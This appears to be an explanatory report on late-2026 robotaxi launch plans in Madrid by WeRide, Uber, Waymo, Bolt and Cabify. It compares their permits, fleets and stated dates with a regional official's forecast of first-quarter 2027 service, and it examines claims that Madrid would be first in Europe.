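WeRide kept to its end-2026 launch target in October, while Waymo and Bolt announced robotaxi plans for Madrid. On 1 December, a regional official gave a later launch date. WeRide's vans were still not carrying paying passengers.

### The target through the autumn

Journalists interpreted the June announcement differently. Just Auto reported that a service would begin "later this year", with rides through Uber's app. *Robotaxis on the streets of Madrid soon*, an article on the French business-travel site Voyages d'Affaires, described a plan to test autonomous vehicles within the year. The companies would have met a target of testing alone in September, but their permit announcement that month set the end of 2026 as the date for "commercial operations", as Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

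Some of the press expected passengers sooner. Vallejo wrote in his July headline that Madrid was preparing to have robotaxis "this autumn". The vans were on the road by then, but only for tests.

WeRide's latest clear statement of the date appears to be the one Monika reported on 22 October. On the same day, Marcos Rueda of the Spanish news site Don Porqué gave two different years in his article *Robotaxis en Madrid* (Rueda, 2026). He wrote in the summary that Waymo, Uber and Bolt would compete in Madrid, with commercial services planned for 2027. Further down, he wrote that Uber expected to offer paid rides with an operator on board before the end of 2026. Both can be right if 2027 is the date for driverless rides.

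Progress in Madrid looked slower. On 6 November, with 55 days left in the year, Hombrados said the tests were only starting. Two weeks later, WeRide's third-quarter results still described the Madrid launch as yet to come. The companies were not necessarily late, because a supervised service in a small area needs less preparation than a driverless one, but they had little time left to finish checking routes and rehearse the service with staff.

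### Waymo's plan

Waymo announced on 20 October that it would come to Madrid, its first market in Spain. According to Rueda, Waymo already had its permit from the DGT, so the DGT approved a second robotaxi project within about six weeks of announcing the first. Luis A. found 16 Waymo vehicles in the DGT's register, under authorisation FVA-03/2026. With AVOMO's 20, that made 36 robotaxis authorised for testing.

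Waymo plans to have its staff first drive electric Jaguar I-PACE cars manually to record the streets and learn how local drivers, cyclists and pedestrians behave. The system would then take over the driving, with a trained specialist at the wheel. Waymo would remove the specialist once it had finished its checks and obtained the necessary permits.

Browning (2026) reported in *Waymo joins Uber and WeRide in Madrid robotaxi race* that the manual driving would start "in the coming weeks" and that Waymo planned a fully autonomous service for 2027. Four days later, Herrera Nieto (2026) announced the arrival of "driverless" robotaxis in *Robotaxis sin conductor llegan a Madrid, Getafe y Alcobendas*, although Waymo's plan at that point was for a person to do all the driving.

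Unlike WeRide and Uber, Waymo does not appear to plan paid rides with an employee in the car in Madrid, so its first public rides there would be driverless. WeRide could therefore open the city's first robotaxi service, and Waymo could still offer the first driverless rides. At its Abu Dhabi pace, WeRide would not start driverless rides in Madrid before late November 2027. Waymo could spend most of 2027 preparing and still start before then.

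Waymo's date is credible because the company has far more experience running driverless services than WeRide. Rueda put Waymo's worldwide total at 500,000 autonomous rides a week. WeRide's first 20 vans in Madrid would provide 2,800 rides a week if each made 20 a day.

But Waymo faces the same Spanish rules. Unless the government finishes the traffic decree, Waymo will have to run its driverless cars under a test authorisation, with the compulsory remote operators that Luis A. described. It could also launch as late as 31 December 2027 and still meet its target.

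Waymo's initial test area includes the city of Madrid, Alcobendas and Getafe, an industrial and university town to the south. The company intends to drive day and night. WeRide's vans are in Alcobendas and Hortaleza, including the area around Arturo Soria avenue, so the two fleets may share some streets in the north. Alcobendas and Getafe are nearly 30 kilometres apart, on opposite sides of the capital. To offer rides between them, Waymo's cars will have to drive through the city centre or use the motorways around it.

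The rivalry is awkward for WeRide's partners, Uber and AVOMO, because they also work with Waymo. Uber's customers in Austin and Atlanta ride in Waymo cars that AVOMO looks after. In Madrid, Waymo will take bookings through its own app, Rueda wrote, and compete with both companies. WeRide and Waymo also share a supplier, Geely. Its Farizon brand worked with WeRide on the GXR, and Waymo has presented prototypes built with Geely that have no steering wheel or pedals.

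### Bolt and Cabify

Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company, announced its own plan on 21 October, the day after Waymo. It will use cars from the American manufacturer Lucid, with Nvidia's Hyperion hardware platform and Alpamayo driving software. According to Luis A., the programme is to start in 2027, and its cars will at first only collect data to develop and test the system. Bolt hopes this will lead to a fleet of at least 25,000 vehicles.

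Rueda wrote that Bolt had given no firm date and that the industry expected its trials in early 2027. The two accounts are consistent, because Bolt has named a year for collecting data but does not appear to have said when passengers will be able to ride.

Cabify's plans are even vaguer. Dans wrote in June that it was preparing an autonomous service in the region, along with Uber and Bolt, but it does not appear to have announced a developer, a car or an opening date. Cabify already has customers in Madrid, so it could enter the market fairly quickly by signing an agreement with a developer, as Uber did.

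| Company | DGT robotaxi permit in October | Test cars | Area | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeRide, with Uber and AVOMO | Yes | 20 GXR vans | Hortaleza and Alcobendas | Supervised paid rides by the end of 2026 |
| Waymo | Yes | 16 Jaguar I-PACEs | Madrid, Alcobendas and Getafe | Driverless service in 2027 |
| Bolt | None listed | Lucid cars, number not announced | Madrid among its first destinations | Data collection from 2027 |
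| Cabify | None listed | None announced | None announced | No date |

The competition gives WeRide a reason to open early, but not to cut its tests short. No other company in the table plans to carry passengers in 2026, and Waymo would have to finish its manual and supervised driving within a few months to open in the first quarter of 2027. WeRide could probably launch in February or March and still be first in Madrid, and a crash caused by haste would do it much more harm than that delay.

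### The figure of 100 robotaxis

Rueda also reported, without naming a source, that the regional government had authorised an initial deployment of up to 100 autonomous vehicles in the test phase. But the DGT, not the regional government, authorises test vehicles, and its register contained only 36 on the day he published his article.

The figure of 100 probably comes from the plan that Vallejo described in July, which limits the number of reused VTC licences to 100. A company would still need a DGT authorisation for every car. Rueda listed 100 robotaxis as "authorised" in one place but wrote in another that the deployment "could reach" 100.

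The regional government does not appear to have officially announced the figure, so it is safer to treat it as a reported plan than as a permit. The ceiling would not limit the first launch, because WeRide and Waymo could put all 36 of their test cars into service and leave 64 licences unused.

### The first-quarter date

Luis Miguel Torres, who heads the region's transport administration, said in an interview that he expected passenger service to begin in the first quarter of 2027. Noticia reported on 1 December that this was the first time anyone had given such a date. In the first stage, any passenger would be able to order a ride, but the service would have few cars and cover a limited zone.

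Noticia's report is one paragraph long and names neither WeRide nor Uber. Torres was very probably talking about their project, or about a regional pilot in which their cars would be the first to carry passengers, because Waymo was just beginning its manual driving and Bolt had not started collecting data. The description of a few cars in a limited zone also matches WeRide's testing of 20 vans in an area of about 25 square kilometres.

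The main statements about the date do not all describe the same thing:

| Date in 2026 | Source of the estimate | What it expected |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Uber | Autonomous vehicles in Madrid before the end of 2026 |
| 2 June | WeRide, Uber and AVOMO | A commercial pilot later in 2026 |
| 10 September | WeRide, Uber and AVOMO | Commercial operations by the end of 2026, subject to conditions |
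| 20 September | DGT | A long road to the market |
| 22 October | WeRide | A commercial service by the end of 2026, subject to conditions |
| 1 December | Luis Miguel Torres | Passenger service in the first quarter of 2027 |

Torres's estimate deserves more weight than WeRide's because it is 40 days newer and the region controls the VTC licences that the companies need for paid rides. WeRide knows better than Torres how well its vans are driving, but good driving is not enough to open the service. If the region does not expect to be ready until 2027, the companies probably cannot start charging passengers in December.

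Both dates could still be right in a narrow sense if the companies carry a few invited guests in late December and open to everyone by March. They could then announce a launch in 2026, but it would not be a commercial service, because the public could not book it. A longer version of the interview may also have included a condition that a one-paragraph summary in another language left out.

A first-quarter launch may be optimistic, because regional elections are due in May 2027 and the government has a political reason to want robotaxis on the streets before then. If Torres is right, the service would open between one and 90 days after the companies' deadline, and at most 202 days after they announced the permit.

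Neither WeRide nor Uber appears to have publicly withdrawn the end-2026 target. This is weak evidence that they still expected to meet it, because a delay of a few weeks involving 20 vans would matter little to WeRide's investors, and the companies could later explain a delay by citing the conditions they had attached to the date. A guest column in El Español on 2 December described the change in Madrid's transport as still to come.

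### Would Madrid be first in Europe?

The claim to be first has become stronger during the year. In February, Thykjaer wrote that Uber's plan would make Madrid "one of the first European cities" with driverless taxis. In July, Vallejo wrote that Madrid was about to become the first capital in the European Union with driverless cars on its streets. On 10 September, the Comunidad de Madrid announced in a headline that the region would be the first in Europe with an autonomous car and taxi service.

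These claims are hard to compare because a "service" can mean anything from a free trial for invited guests to a fleet with no employees on board. The table lists separately the features that matter most to a passenger.

| City | Companies | Can the public book? | Do passengers pay? | Safety operator on board? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb | Verne and Pony.ai | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Opened in April 2026 |
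| London | Uber and Wayve | Planned | Planned | Yes, at first | Due by the end of summer 2026; opening unconfirmed |
| Madrid | WeRide, Uber and AVOMO | Planned | Planned | Yes, at first | Not open in early December 2026 |
| Zurich region | WeRide, Uber and Rydera | Planned | Not announced | Driverless only later | Apparently not open in late November 2026 |
| Munich | Uber and Momenta | Not announced | Not announced | Unclear | Still awaited in June 2026 |

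Zagreb's service disproves the regional government's claim. This is true even if Verne had employees in its cars at first, since Madrid's service is also due to begin with operators. Zagreb's service also disproves Vallejo's narrower version, because Zagreb is the capital of an EU country.

The region could defend its headline only by giving "autonomous cars and taxis" a special meaning, such as a scheme that also includes licensed taxis. That might be new in Europe, but most readers would not understand the headline that way. WeRide makes a much more modest claim, that it will open the first commercial robotaxi service in *Spain*, and that claim could still come true in 2027.

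London may also have been ahead of Madrid. According to Ara's *More than one hundred thousand Londoners are already waiting for the robotaxis*, Uber planned to open a paid service there with Wayve "before the end of summer". Each car would have a safety driver at the wheel, and the companies hoped to get a driverless permit in 2027. It is unclear whether the service opened on time, but if it did, London had a supervised service more than three months before the Madrid deadline.

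Uber's approach is nearly the same in the two cities. The London cars are legally minicabs, which passengers must book in advance, much like VTC cars in Madrid. By starting with paid rides and a person at the wheel, Uber can use an existing type of hire-car service while it waits for driverless rules. Of the two developers, Wayve has been testing its software since 2018, while WeRide is bringing Madrid a system that already runs without operators abroad. WeRide began mapping Madrid's streets in September.

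The London waiting list also suggests that an opening could change little for most residents. London has about nine million people, and more than 100,000 had expressed interest in the service. The same proportion of the city of Madrid's population would be about 38,000 people. If 20 vans each made 20 trips a day, they would need 95 days to give each person one ride, and longer if some people rode twice. So even if anyone could order a robotaxi, as Torres promised, one would not usually be available.

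Madrid has a better chance of launching before Munich, where Uber plans to work with the Chinese developer Momenta. Voyages d'Affaires suggested this in June, when the Munich service had not yet started. Waymo also lists Munich and London among its new markets. In October, Uber and Pony.ai added Manchester to their plans, according to the headline of another article by Browning.

Frank McCleary, a partner at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, told Browning that Madrid could help prove the commercial model while London served as a test of what the technology could do. Madrid's roads and rules might also let companies move towards a full service sooner than in more complex markets.

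He may be right about the roads, at least on the wide avenues of the north-east. The rules are less of an advantage than he suggested, because the traffic decree, and probably the region's conditions for paid rides, were still unfinished in December. A supervised launch could show whether people in Madrid want to use robotaxis and whether AVOMO can keep them running, but not that the business makes money, since it would still be paying operators.
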